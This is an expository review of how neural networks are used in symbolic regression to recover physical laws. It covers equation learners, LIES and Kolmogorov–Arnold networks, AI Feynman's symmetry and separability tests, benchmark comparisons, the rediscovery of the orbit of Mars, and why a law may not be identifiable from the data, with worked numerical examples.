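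SymbolNet did better on a second task, estimating an angle in collisions that produce a Higgs boson and two top quarks. Bahl and colleagues gave it units that work on whole momentum vectors and can change the frame of reference. Given complete information in the right frame, SymbolNet and PySR both found the exact structure of the known formula. With blurred measurements and a missing neutrino, SymbolNet was slightly more accurate than PySR, and both kept up to 80% of the information about the symmetry, compared with about 60% for the standard reconstruction. However, training was unstable, so the researchers had to split it into three stages, and they averaged only the runs that converged.

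### LIES

Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression*, use only four units in each layer: logarithm, identity, exponential and sine. Products and quotients come from the rules

ab = exp(ln a + ln b)  and  a/b = exp(ln a − ln b)

They criticise the 2018 equation learner because it divides only in the last layer and handles exponents, logarithms and roots poorly. They also say it has no procedure for obtaining compact formulas, but its penalty, its clamping of small weights and its selection rule serve that purpose.

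After training with a sparsity penalty, their software removes every weight that hardly affects the output, converts the network to a formula, rounds the constants and refits them. One run takes about 10 minutes on a graphics processor.

Montazerin and colleagues tested this on 61 equations from the AI Feynman benchmark, with three runs for each. They left out equations with more than four variables and those with trigonometric functions of negative inputs. The network recovered 30 equations in at least one run. They report a success rate of 98.9%, but only over those 30 equations, which works out to about 49% over all 61. That was still higher than the rates of the other programs they compared on the same equations. Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 equations of the benchmark.

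Without refitting the constants, the rate on the 30 equations fell to 20%. The choice of units explains some of the gaps. A logarithm needs a positive input, so the network struggles to multiply anything by a sine that can be negative. An expression such as √(x² + y² + z²) needs a deep network, which is hard to prune.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

All these networks start from a fixed list of functions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, let the network learn its functions first and name them later. The idea comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written using only addition and functions of one variable:

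f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) puts a learned curve on every connection and only adds at the nodes. Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Multiplication, for example, needs no unit of its own, because

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

One node can compute x + y from two straight lines, another x² + y² from two parabolas, and two further curves combine them.

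Researchers had long dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning because the curves it guarantees can be jagged or even fractal, which no network could learn. Liu and colleagues argue that functions in science are usually smooth and built from simple parts, and that a deeper network than the theorem prescribes can often represent them with smooth curves. They prove that when such a representation exists, the error bound with cubic pieces shrinks as the inverse fourth power of the number of pieces, so doubling that number divides the bound by 16. They also report that small KANs match or beat larger MLPs on small scientific problems.

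A KAN is not yet a formula. With two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, it has 15 curves, and with five pieces per curve these take about 120 coefficients. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) sets out the conversion. Training includes a penalty on the average size of each curve, and the software then removes nodes whose curves are all close to zero. For each remaining curve, it tries functions such as sine or the exponential and fits four constants:

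y ≈ c · f(ax + b) + d

This brings back the second approximation that the equation learner avoids, and the four constants make it ambiguous. For example, the parabola x² and the curve 200 − 200 cos(0.1x) differ by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1, but at x = 30 the parabola is 900 and the cosine curve is 398.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, converted KANs trained on AI Feynman problems into formulas while changing one setting at a time, such as the random seed, network width or penalty strength. With the standard conversion, small changes often led to different functions and a different final formula. Matching each curve separately also doesn't account for how errors combine. A poor match early in the network distorts the inputs of everything after it.

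To fix this, they test each candidate function inside the network. The software replaces one curve with the function, trains the whole network briefly, records the error and restores the curve. After trying every function, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. This reduced the median test error by up to 99.8% in their experiments. The method is slow because it needs a short training run for every function on every curve. They also propose a faster version that chooses among the functions during training.

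*KAN-SR* (2025) offers a rule for choosing among functions that fit almost equally well, penalising each by a complexity score set by hand. Sovrano and colleagues turned such a penalty off in their experiments. They argue that in these close cases the hand-set score decides the outcome and can favour a simple function that is wrong.

Others have changed the network. *KAN 2.0* (2024) starts training with few connections, because formulas usually correspond to sparse networks. *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) builds its units from named functions applied to learned mixtures of the inputs, which makes it similar to an equation learner. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) scores how well a sum of a few named functions matches each active curve. Large terms that cancel each other could make a poor match look good, so the researchers repeated the scoring with a limit on the size of each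 term. Of the 6,132 scores, 94.7% stayed the same.

### Compared with fitting a formula afterwards

When the network is itself the formula, the only error is between the network and the law. Equation learners and SymbolNet have this advantage, but KANs do not. Training the formula together with an encoder can also produce variables that suit the formula, which searching for a formula after the network is trained cannot do.

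Operators constrain a symbolic network more than they constrain an evolutionary search. PySR also needs a list of operators, but it can repeat and nest them freely up to the complexity limit. In a symbolic network, the researcher fixes the number of units of each kind and the number of layers before training. Every operator must also have well-behaved gradients, so division and logarithms need thresholds.

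Getting stuck during training is a more serious problem for these networks than for an MLP. Kim and colleagues explain that an MLP has many solutions that predict almost equally well, so it hardly matters which one training reaches. A formula search has to find one particular solution, and a nearby one with similar error may have a completely different form.

Evolutionary search also gives the researcher more formulas to choose from. One PySR run returns a Pareto front, whereas a symbolic network returns one formula per training run, whose length depends on how strongly the researcher prunes. Tsoi and colleagues ran 40 trials per dataset, with different settings, to trace the trade-off between accuracy and length.

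## Using a network to detect symmetry and separability

A neural network can help find a formula even if it is not itself converted into one. AI Feynman evaluates the network at points with no measurements to find out whether the unknown function splits into functions of fewer variables, then searches for a formula for each piece.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) explain in *AI Feynman* why detecting symmetry needs a neural network. To test directly whether a function depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, one compares its values at two points with the same difference but different positions. But if the difference at one point is 1.61803, a table of measurements will almost never contain a second point with exactly that difference. A network trained on the table can estimate the function's value at such a point.

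### The order of the steps

The program tries the cheapest methods first:

1. **Dimensional analysis.** The program writes the units of each variable as powers of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt, and solves linear equations to find combinations without units. This usually reduces the number of variables. Sometimes only a constant is left to find.
2. **Polynomial fit.** It fits polynomials up to degree 4 and accepts one if the error is small enough.
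3. **Brute-force search.** It tries every expression in order of length, with three sets of operators in turn, until one fits or time runs out.
4. **Network tests.** It trains an MLP with six hidden layers on the data. If the network's error on held-out data (its validation error) is below 1%, the program uses the network to look for symmetries, then for separability, and then for pairs of variables that simplify the function when they are equal.

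Whenever a network test succeeds, the program creates one or two smaller problems and runs the whole procedure on each. It also repeats the polynomial and brute-force steps on transformed outputs, such as the square or the logarithm. For example, the formula for the distance between two points contains a square root, but its square is a polynomial.

### Both tests on one function

For translational symmetry, the program adds 1 to two variables at every data point and measures how much the network's output changes:

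mismatch = rms[ f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1) ] / rms[ f ]

where rms is the root mean square over the data. If the mismatch is less than 7 times the validation error, the program replaces the two variables with their difference. Similar tests check for a sum, a product or a ratio.

The test for multiplicative separability uses the average values c₁ and c₂ of the two variables:

mismatch = rms[ f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂) ] / rms[ f ]

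If f(x₁, x₂) is a product g(x₁)h(x₂), then for constants c₁ and c₂ the fraction f(x₁, c₂)f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂) equals g(x₁)h(c₂)g(c₁)h(x₂) / [g(c₁)h(c₂)], which simplifies to f(x₁, x₂). The program allows the fraction to differ from f by up to 10 times the validation error. For sums, it uses f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂) instead of the fraction.

An invented example is f(x, y, m) = m(x − y)², with x between 3 and 7 and both y and m between 1 and 5. The averages of x, y and m are 5, 3 and 3. At x = 4, y = 1, m = 2, the function equals 18.

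| Test | Value to compare with 18 | Mismatch over all points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift x and y together | f(5, 2, 2) = 18 | 0 | pass |
| Shift x and m together | f(5, 1, 3) = 48 | 1.07 | fail |
| Split m from x and y | f(5, 3, 2) · f(4, 1, 3) / f(5, 3, 3) = 8 · 27 / 12 = 18 | 0 | pass |
| Split x from y and m | f(4, 3, 3) · f(5, 1, 2) / f(5, 3, 3) = 3 · 32 / 12 = 8 | 0.41 | fail |

With a validation error of 0.1%, the limits are 0.007 for symmetry and 0.010 for separability. A real network's mismatches would not be exactly zero in the passing rows, but they would be far smaller than in the failing rows.

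A weakness of the symmetry test is that its result depends partly on how well the network extrapolates. Udrescu and Tegmark sampled most variables uniformly between 1 and 5, so adding 1 to two such variables moves 44% of the points outside the network's training range.

### From nine variables to two short problems

Newton's law of gravitation has nine variables when written with coordinates:

F = G m₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

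AI Feynman solved it as follows:

1. Dimensional analysis left six ratios: m₂/m₁, and the other five coordinates each divided by x₁. The new output was F divided by Gm₁²/x₁².
2. The network showed that the two y ratios matter only through their difference, and after a restart, the same for the two z ratios. Four variables remained: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the two differences g and h.
3. The separability test split the function into one part that depends on a and another that depends on b, g and h.
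4. The polynomial fit solved both parts. The first is a. The second is 1/[(b − 1)² + g² + h²], which becomes a polynomial when inverted.

Multiplying the parts and restoring the units gives the law. The run took about 100 minutes and needed a million data points, and it worked only with noise of 0.001% or less. Without dimensional analysis, the program still found the law but had to use the network six times.

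### Results on the Feynman equations

Udrescu and Tegmark collected 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and allowed two hours of processor time for each. AI Feynman solved all 100, and Eureqa solved 71. They had adjusted AI Feynman's settings on these equations, so they also tested both programs on 20 harder ones from other physics textbooks, which they had set aside until the settings were final. AI Feynman solved 90% of these, and Eureqa solved 15%.

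The network contributed less to the first result than the program's design suggests. The published list of methods shows a network-based step for only about seven of the 100 equations, and units and brute force were enough for the rest. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) calculates that dimensional analysis alone solves 26 of the 117 equations in a version of this dataset. The network mattered more on the harder set, where it helped solve seven of the 18 equations that the program solved. It also mattered more when Udrescu and Tegmark switched off dimensional analysis, and the program then solved 93 of the 100.

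The approach depends on the structure of physical laws. AI Feynman scored 66.7% and Eureqa scored 48.9% on a third test set, made up mostly of arbitrary combinations of functions.

One of the two failures on the harder set happened because the method missed a split. After dimensional analysis, the formula for the power of gravitational waves is −32a²(1 + a)/(5b⁵), a product of a function of a and a function of b. But b⁵ varies so widely that the network was not accurate enough for the separability test to detect this. Without the split, the brute-force search would have needed about two years.

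### Reading structure from gradients

The first version of AI Feynman could replace two variables only with their sum, difference, product or ratio. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) removed this limit by using the network's gradients, which measure how steeply its output changes with each input.

Suppose x and y affect f only through a combination h(x, y), so that f = g[h(x, y), z]. Changing z can alter the slopes of f with respect to x and y, but not their ratio. For f = z/(x² + y²) at x = 3 and y = 4, the slopes are in the ratio 3 to 4 for every nonzero z. For f = xz + y, the slopes are z and 1, so the ratio is 1 to 1 at z = 1 and 3 to 1 at z = 3.

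The program computes the slopes at many values of z and measures how much their direction varies, where 0 means no variation. It does this for every group of up to three variables and picks the group with the least variation. It can therefore establish that a combination exists before starting the slow search for its formula.

Gradients reveal two other patterns. In the first, f = g(h(x)), so all the variables enter through one combination h. The program looks for an h that is simpler than f and whose gradient points in the same direction as f's. In the second, f = F[g(x₁) + h(x₂)]. The ratio of f's partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ is then a function of x₁ times a function of x₂.

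For the relativistic sum of four velocities, the program found that the first two appear only in the combination (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), with the speed of light set to 1, and replaced them with a single variable. It then combined that variable with the third velocity in the same way, and a brute-force search solved the remaining two-variable problem.

The new version also keeps a Pareto front for each piece, measuring both complexity and error in bits. The table shows the share of equations solved, as reported by Udrescu and colleagues. They give the first version's share on the harder set as 85% instead of 90%.

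| Test set | Eureqa | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder equations | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| 12 equations with modular structure | 42% | 42% | 100% |

The last row favours the new version because Udrescu and colleagues chose those equations to have the kinds of structure it detects. They also report a large improvement on noisy data, where the new version solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations at a noise level of 0.1.

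These tests help only when a function has more than one variable. In one failure, the program correctly separated β − 5 from an expression in α, but that expression was too long for brute force and the program had no way to split it further.

### What one wrong split does

Researchers can see when a missed split leaves a problem unsolved, as with the gravitational waves, but a false split can be harder to notice because it can produce a wrong formula that fits well.

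In an invented example, the data follow the relativistic sum of two velocities, w = (u + v)/(1 + uv), but cover only speeds between 0 and 0.3 of the speed of light, where the law is close to u + v. The function can't be split into a part in u plus a part in v, but its mismatch in the additive test is only 1.4%. If the validation error is 0.1%, the mismatch limit is 1% and the program correctly rejects the split, but if the validation error is 0.2%, the limit is 2% and the program wrongly accepts it.

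It then looks for one formula in u and another in v. Even if it solves both perfectly, the result is

w = (u + 0.15)/(1 + 0.15u) + (v + 0.15)/(1 + 0.15v) − 0.293

| u = v | True law | Formula after the false split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.386 |
| 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.568 |
| 0.6 | 0.882 | 1.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 1.557 |

The formula fits well up to 0.3 and predicts speeds faster than light further out. The program can't correct this later, because no step after the split handles u and v together, so the product uv can't reappear. The program also loosens the tolerance for the pieces to ten times the validation error, so the misfit doesn't stop the search. Brute force would find a law this short before the network tests began, but the program could fail in this way on a longer law with a similar near-symmetry.

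Udrescu and colleagues argue that noise in the network's fit generally hides structure, so the program misses formulas rather than inventing them. Their argument doesn't cover a law that is almost separable over the measured range. The second version of the program replaces the fixed limits with a ranking of possible splits, which avoids some errors. But to save time, it follows only the most accurate split at each step, so a wrong choice still affects everything that follows.

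### Symmetries hidden by the choice of coordinates

Sometimes a symmetry appears only after a change of variables that nobody has thought of. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, trained networks to find such changes.

One method expresses each symmetry as a differential equation. For example, if a quantity T doesn't change when everything shifts along x, then ∂T/∂x = 0. The average square of ∂T/∂x therefore measures how badly T violates the symmetry in a given set of coordinates. A network is trained to transform the coordinates so that this violation is as small as possible. The transformation has to be reversible, so the network cannot reach zero violation by discarding information.

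If the violation falls below 0.001, Liu and Tegmark run AI Feynman on the network's outputs to obtain a formula for the coordinate change. Unlike the original use of AI Feynman, this is symbolic distillation. Because the original equations are known, one can check the formula by substituting it into them and seeing whether the violation becomes exactly zero.

In one test, they disguised an oscillator, ẋ = p and ṗ = −x, as

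ȧ = (1 + a) ln(1 + b) and ḃ = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a)

Rotating the plane of x and p doesn't change the form of the original equations. The disguised equations don't seem to have this symmetry, but the method recovered it, and it appears when x = 2 ln(1 + a) and p = 2 ln(1 + b).

The method found the hidden symmetries in all six test systems. One was Schwarzschild's description of space and time around a black hole that does not rotate. Physicists took 17 years to find a time coordinate that makes space look the same at every position. The network learned this coordinate, and AI Feynman returned its formula:

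t′ = t + 2M [2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))], with u = √(r/2M)

where M is the black hole's mass and r the distance from its centre.

Another test used a model of an expanding universe with negative curvature, which is really empty, flat space in unusual coordinates. The violation fell below 0.001 for this model but stayed above 0.001 for two similar models with other curvatures, which served as controls because they are not flat.

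Liu and Tegmark started from exact equations, not measurements, and their method can test only for symmetries that the user lists in advance. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a related method, latent space symmetry discovery, which also learns new coordinates but measures symmetry violations using finite transformations, such as a rotation by some angle, instead of infinitesimal ones. Other methods in the review look for discrete symmetries.

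### Independent benchmarks

SRBench is a standard benchmark that tests many programs under one protocol. Its problems with known answers are 116 Feynman equations and 14 equations for systems that change over time. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) quotes SRBench's published results for AI Feynman and adds those of a new method. The table shows the share of Feynman equations recovered, with noise given relative to the typical size of the output.

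| Noise | AI Feynman | Vitrify Exact Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8% | 74.1% |
| 0.1% | 33.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

AI Feynman's 55.8% was the best published rate on these equations without noise, but far below the 100% that Udrescu and Tegmark reported. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the gap, because SRBench's rule, described in the first section, is looser than Udrescu and Tegmark's, which required the difference between formula and law to simplify to zero. However, automatic simplification does miss some correct answers. In the Vitrify tests, 20 formulas got no credit even though they matched the test data to nine decimal places.

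A more likely cause is that Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned their program on the same equations. They also supplied the units of every variable, which SRBench probably did not, but units account for only seven of their 100 solutions.

The gap is larger with noise. Udrescu and Tegmark solved almost half of the equations with 1% noise, compared with 13.0% in SRBench, and Udrescu and colleagues solved 73% at a noise level of 0.1, compared with 0.7% in SRBench. The two noise scales may differ, because Udrescu and colleagues describe adding noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, which would be 1% noise for a law whose outputs are around 10. Udrescu and Tegmark also loosened the tolerances of their polynomial and brute-force steps to suit each noise level, which requires knowing how noisy the data are.

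This kind of program is especially sensitive to noise because each step depends on the one before it. In the first version, 1% noise raises the validation error to the limit above which the program doesn't use the network. With less noise, the network tests still run, but their limits rise with the validation error, so near-symmetries can pass. *Vitrify Exact Learning* reports that gplearn and DSR, two programs without such tests, solved fewer equations but were almost unaffected by noise.

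Symbolic regression programs can also be judged by how accurately their formulas predict. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) lists AI Feynman among the five best SRBench programs for recovering formulas, but notes that several others predict more accurately. In the tests of *EditSR* (2026), some programs' rates of exact recovery fell faster with noise than their rates of accurate prediction.

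*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reviews complaints that the benchmark's averaged scores hide important differences between programs and that its evenly sampled variables don't resemble real measurements.

### Newer methods

Ibata and colleagues, whose program recovered all 120 Feynman equations from noise-free data, also look for general symmetries. For the distance between two points in a plane, their program proposed the combined variable z = (x₀ − x₁)² + (x₂ − x₃)² and then only had to find the exponent 0.5. With 0.1% noise, it solved 103 of the 120 equations, or about 86%. AI Feynman's rate in SRBench was much lower, at 33.1%, but it was measured under a different protocol. In another test, Ibata and colleagues gave their search exact function values and gradients instead of a network's, to measure the search without training errors.

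*InsightSR* (2026) uses a language model to guide the search instead of testing for symmetries, and reports recovering 95% of 100 Feynman equations exactly. The language model may have seen these famous equations in its training data, so this result is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown laws.

### The orbit of Mars

Udrescu and Tegmark opened their paper with Johannes Kepler, who needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Two later studies tried to repeat his discovery with AI Feynman. The first, *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), used 180 positions of Mars from Kepler's tables, which already place the Sun at the centre and the orbit in a plane. The researchers also had to give the program hints about angles and restrict the types of formula it could use.

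A second paper with the main title *Celestial Machine Learning* (Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues, 2023) started from positions as seen from Earth. The data cover 1601 and 1602, a little more than one orbit of Mars. Like the solar-system data described earlier, they come from NASA's HORIZONS service, not from historical sightings.

The researchers ran AI Feynman with the Earth, the Sun and Mars in turn at the centre and merged the three Pareto fronts. With ordinary x, y and z coordinates, most of the surviving formulas were centred on the Sun. One of them was

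r = √(x² + 1.178y²)

where r is the distance from Mars to the Sun. Khoo and colleagues take this as the discovery that the Sun belongs at the centre. But they had asked the program for the distance to the Sun, and in Sun-centred coordinates that distance is √(x² + y² + z²) by definition. The orbit lies in a tilted plane, so z is nearly a fixed multiple of y, and 1.178y² stands in for y² + z². The formula is therefore mostly geometry and would hold for any orbit in that plane. With angles as inputs, the merged front contained almost no Sun-centred formulas.

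A second experiment reduced the number of dimensions. None of the formulas had the form of an ellipse, but most used only one or two directions for each body, which Khoo and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the orbit is flat.

In the final experiment, they supplied both facts, a Sun-centred frame and a flat orbit. The program first returned formulas for a circle. After the researchers removed the distance r from the inputs and asked for y as a function of x, it found an ellipse:

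y = √(−0.99x² − 0.28x + 2.28)

When the inputs were angles, the formulas contained an extra sine term, so the researchers shifted the ellipse by hand and reran the program. This gave r = 1/(0.0549 cos θ + 0.6613), which has the form of Kepler's first law.

| | Half the longest diameter (Earth–Sun distances) | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted values | 1.5237 | 0.0934 |
| Formula in x and y | 1.5241 | 0.0997 |
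| Formula in angles | 1.5227 | 0.0831 |

The sizes are accurate to within 0.1%, but the eccentricities, which measure how much an ellipse differs from a circle, are off by 7% and 11%. The program found the ellipse only after Khoo and colleagues had chosen the frame, the plane and the variables, and they made the last corrections because they knew which formula to expect. This human input weakens their claim that their extensions let AI Feynman make conceptual leaps that previously required human intuition.

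## Why one network yields several formulas, and how one is chosen

AI Feynman found two equations for the elliptical orbit of Mars from the same data, one in x and y and one in angles. A trained network can also yield several formulas. Some are the same function written in different ways, and others are different functions that agree on the inputs used in the search. Training may also determine a hidden quantity in the network only up to a transformation, so many formulas describe it equally well.

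### One function, several spellings

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, trained networks to learn quantities that stay constant in a system, such as energy, and searched for formulas describing what the networks had learned. In one case the expected term was 2 · exp(x + 1), and the search returned exp(x + 1.684). These are nearly the same function because 2 ≈ exp(0.693), so the exact constant would be about 1.693. The returned form has four nodes instead of six, so a search that rewards short formulas ranks it higher.

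A formula's complexity depends on how it is written and which symbols the program has, so the same function can have different complexities. In the notation that Udrescu and Tegmark use for AI Feynman, π takes one symbol if the program has a symbol for it. Otherwise the program has to build it as 2 arcsin 1, which takes five. Writing a function differently does not change its predictions, but it can change the formula's position on the Pareto front and which formula a selection rule picks.

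### Formulas that agree only on the data

In another of Patel and Wetzel's systems, the energy contained x² + x⁴/2 (after doubling, which makes no difference to whether it stays constant). The Pareto front also included a formula with exp(x²) in its place. The series for exp(x²) begins 1 + x² + x⁴/2, and their method ignores added constants, so the two are hard to tell apart when x is small:

| x | x² + x⁴/2 | exp(x²) − 1 |
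|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 8,102 |

The same thing can happen during training. In some experiments, the network itself had learned a polynomial approximation of the true quantity, and Patel and Wetzel fixed this by sampling a wider range of inputs.

### When the data cannot identify the law

A wider range does not help if the inputs always vary together. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, studied this problem for laws that describe how a quantity u changes over time and space. Suppose that a researcher records

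u(t, x) = exp(x − 3t)

The function u = exp(x − 3t) has time derivative u_t = −3u and space derivative u_x = u. It therefore satisfies two laws exactly at every point: u_t = −3u_x, which describes a wave moving at speed 3, and u_t = −3u, which describes decay in place. Measuring the same solution more precisely would not show which law is right.

Scholl and colleagues derive a general condition from a short argument. If two different formulas both give the correct u_t on all the data, their difference is a formula that equals zero on all the data without being zero everywhere. Conversely, anyone who finds such a formula can add it to the law without changing the fit. The law is therefore unique exactly when no formula of the permitted kind, other than zero itself, vanishes on all the data. What this requires depends on which formulas are permitted:

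| Permitted formulas | The law is unique if and only if |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the chosen terms | no term is a weighted sum of the others |
| Polynomials in the chosen terms | no polynomial equation links the terms |
| Any continuous function of the terms | the data come arbitrarily close to every combination of values |

For example, u = sin(x + t) satisfies u_t = u_x, and no other weighted sum of u and u_x fits. But if polynomials are allowed, u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 fits equally well, because sin² + cos² = 1. The last condition in the table almost never holds in practice. Symbolic regression searches a large family of formulas, so it is more prone to this problem than methods that only fit the constants of a known equation.

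A well-known case is the Korteweg–De Vries equation for waves in shallow water, u_t = −6u·u_x − u_xxx, where u_xxx is the third derivative in space. (Scholl and colleagues print the first term with a plus sign, which would require waves of negative height.) A single wave that keeps its shape and moves at speed c solves this equation, but it also solves the simpler u_t = −c·u_x. Recording a second wave at another speed would distinguish the two equations, because the simpler one needs a different c for each wave.

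Scholl and colleagues also developed a numerical test for whether the data fit only one law. It fills a matrix with one column per term and one row per data point, then computes the smallest singular value, which is zero when some column is a weighted sum of the others. Errors in the estimated derivatives can make this value nonzero even when several laws fit. For exp(x − 3t), with 60,000 points and a simple estimate of the derivatives, the smallest singular value was 10, which wrongly suggests a unique law. As they made the estimates more accurate, it fell exponentially towards zero.

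These results assume noise-free data. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) extends them to noisy data and gives thresholds for judging uniqueness, including when there is too much noise to tell. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a further result on systems of linear equations. Systems in which each variable depends on only a few others have a real chance of being unidentifiable, unlike those in which every variable affects every other. For example, two variables might decay at the same rate without influencing each other. Their ratio would never change during a run, so a multiple of either one could replace the other in the equations.

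A network does not remove this kind of ambiguity, because its output for combinations of u and u_x absent from the training data depends only on its inductive bias.

### Hidden quantities

Networks also compute internal quantities that nobody measured, and training may not determine their form. For example, a network's messages could be either forces or accelerations, and several coordinate changes can reveal a hidden symmetry equally well.

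*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) presents a method for a common form of this problem. If a task depends on a quantity g, a unit in the network may instead compute f = φ(g), where φ is any invertible function, such as cubing. Later layers can undo φ, so f is as useful to the network as g. But φ may be very complicated, and a formula search on the values of f would have to find φ and g together.

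Wetzel compares gradients, which list the slope with respect to each input, because φ does not affect their direction:

∇f = φ′(g) · ∇g

At any point φ′(g) is a single number, so it changes only the length of the gradient. For g = x₁² + 2x₂² at the point (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 4). If the network computes g³, its gradient there is (54, 108), which points the same way. The method scales all gradients to length 1 and uses PySR's search engine to find a formula whose gradients match the network's. AI Feynman 2.0 relies on the same property when it looks for combined variables.

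Wetzel tested the method on networks trained to sort 10,000 points into two classes according to a known rule. For the rule x₁² + 2x₂² > 1, the search returned x₁² + 2x₂². The method cannot recover the threshold of 1, because adding a constant does not change a gradient. It also cannot handle functions of a single variable, whose gradient has no direction apart from its sign. Wetzel suggests finding φ afterwards with ordinary symbolic regression, a much easier search because φ has only one input.

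Wetzel counts four of the first six experiments as exact recoveries and two as very good approximations. For the rule x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5, the closest formula was 0.712x₁ + x₂. The paper prints a minus sign before the first term, which does not fit its next step. Dividing by 0.712 and squaring gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². The coefficients are close, but no choice of φ makes the formula equal to the true quantity, because the formula is constant along straight lines and the true quantity is constant along curves.

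In another experiment, the rule was that a ratio A/B exceeds 1, and the search returned A − B. Wetzel suggests that the search found a series approximation of the ratio. A simpler reason the difference works is that A/B > 1 and A − B > 0 are the same condition when B is positive. The training labels show only which side of the boundary a point lies on, so they give no reason to prefer the ratio over the difference.

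The seventh experiment shows why a formula that classifies the data correctly may not explain the network. In one class both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1, and in the other both were below 1. A formula fitted directly to the labels used only x₁x₂. The gradient method showed that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both formulas classify all such data correctly, but they disagree on a point with x₁x₂ = 1.2 and x₃x₄ = 0.2, which belongs to neither class.

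Patel and Wetzel applied the method to networks that learn from comparisons. Each example consists of two measurements from one trajectory and one from another, and training pushes the network to give similar outputs for the first two and a different output for the third. Energy meets this requirement, but so does any invertible function of energy. The gradient method returned v² + x² for an oscillator whose energy is ½v² + ½x².

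The network may also be able to learn any of several constant quantities. The trace and determinant of a matrix both stay the same under a change of coordinates, and the networks tended to learn the trace. To obtain the determinant, Patel and Wetzel had to train on examples in which all the matrices had the same trace.

They report correct formulas in all 12 experiments, but they chose the formula on each Pareto front that was closest to the known answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer needs another way to choose.

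### Measuring complexity

The formulas exp(x²) − 1 and x² + x⁴/2, which agreed for small x, illustrate how measures of complexity differ. Suppose the polynomial is the true law and the data are 100 points with x between 0 and 0.5. The search can write the formulas as exp(x·x) − 1 and x·x·(1 + 0.5·x·x).

| Measure | exp(x²) − 1 | x² + x⁴/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 6 | 11 |
| Nodes, with an exponential counting as 3 | 8 | 11 |
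| AI Feynman, bits for the formula | 11 to 15 | 25 to 29 |
| Minimum description length, bits for the tree | 14 | 26 |

The wrong formula is simpler by all four measures. A user would have to give an exponential a weight above 6 to reverse the order, and no general principle determines the right weight.

AI Feynman's measure combines complexity and error:

description length = log₂ N + λ · log₂(max(1, ε / 10⁻¹⁵))

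N is the formula's position in the list of all the strings the program tries, shortest first, and ε is the root mean square error. The table gives ranges because the position depends on the order of strings of equal length. The table uses one of the program's three symbol sets and assumes that the program solves for the factor ½ separately. If λ is the number of data points, the two terms are roughly the numbers of bits needed to store the formula and its errors. Udrescu and Tegmark set λ to the square root of that number, here 10, to favour simpler formulas.

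With exact data, the polynomial has no error, while the exponential has an error of about 0.0008, which adds 395 bits to its description length and makes the polynomial the clear choice. If the measurements have random errors of about 0.01, both formulas fit about equally well, and the difference in the error term shrinks to 0.04 bits. The exponential is then chosen because its description length is more than 10 bits shorter.

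Minimum description length (MDL) applies the same idea in more detail. *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) gives the description length as L(D) = L(D|H) + L(H), where L(H) is the length of the formula and L(D|H) is the length of the data's deviations from it. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues use, L(H) includes k · log n for a tree with k nodes and n different symbols, plus a term for each fitted constant that depends on how precisely the data determine it.

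MDL favours more complicated formulas as the data grow. With errors of 0.01, each measurement favours the polynomial by only about 0.004 bits. It would take about 2,800 measurements to make up the 12-bit difference between the trees, and more if the bits needed to encode the constants are included. Bartlett and colleagues regard this caution as a strength, because with too few data a simpler formula is more likely to extrapolate reasonably. In this example, however, the simpler formula extrapolates badly and is about 160 times too large at x = 3.

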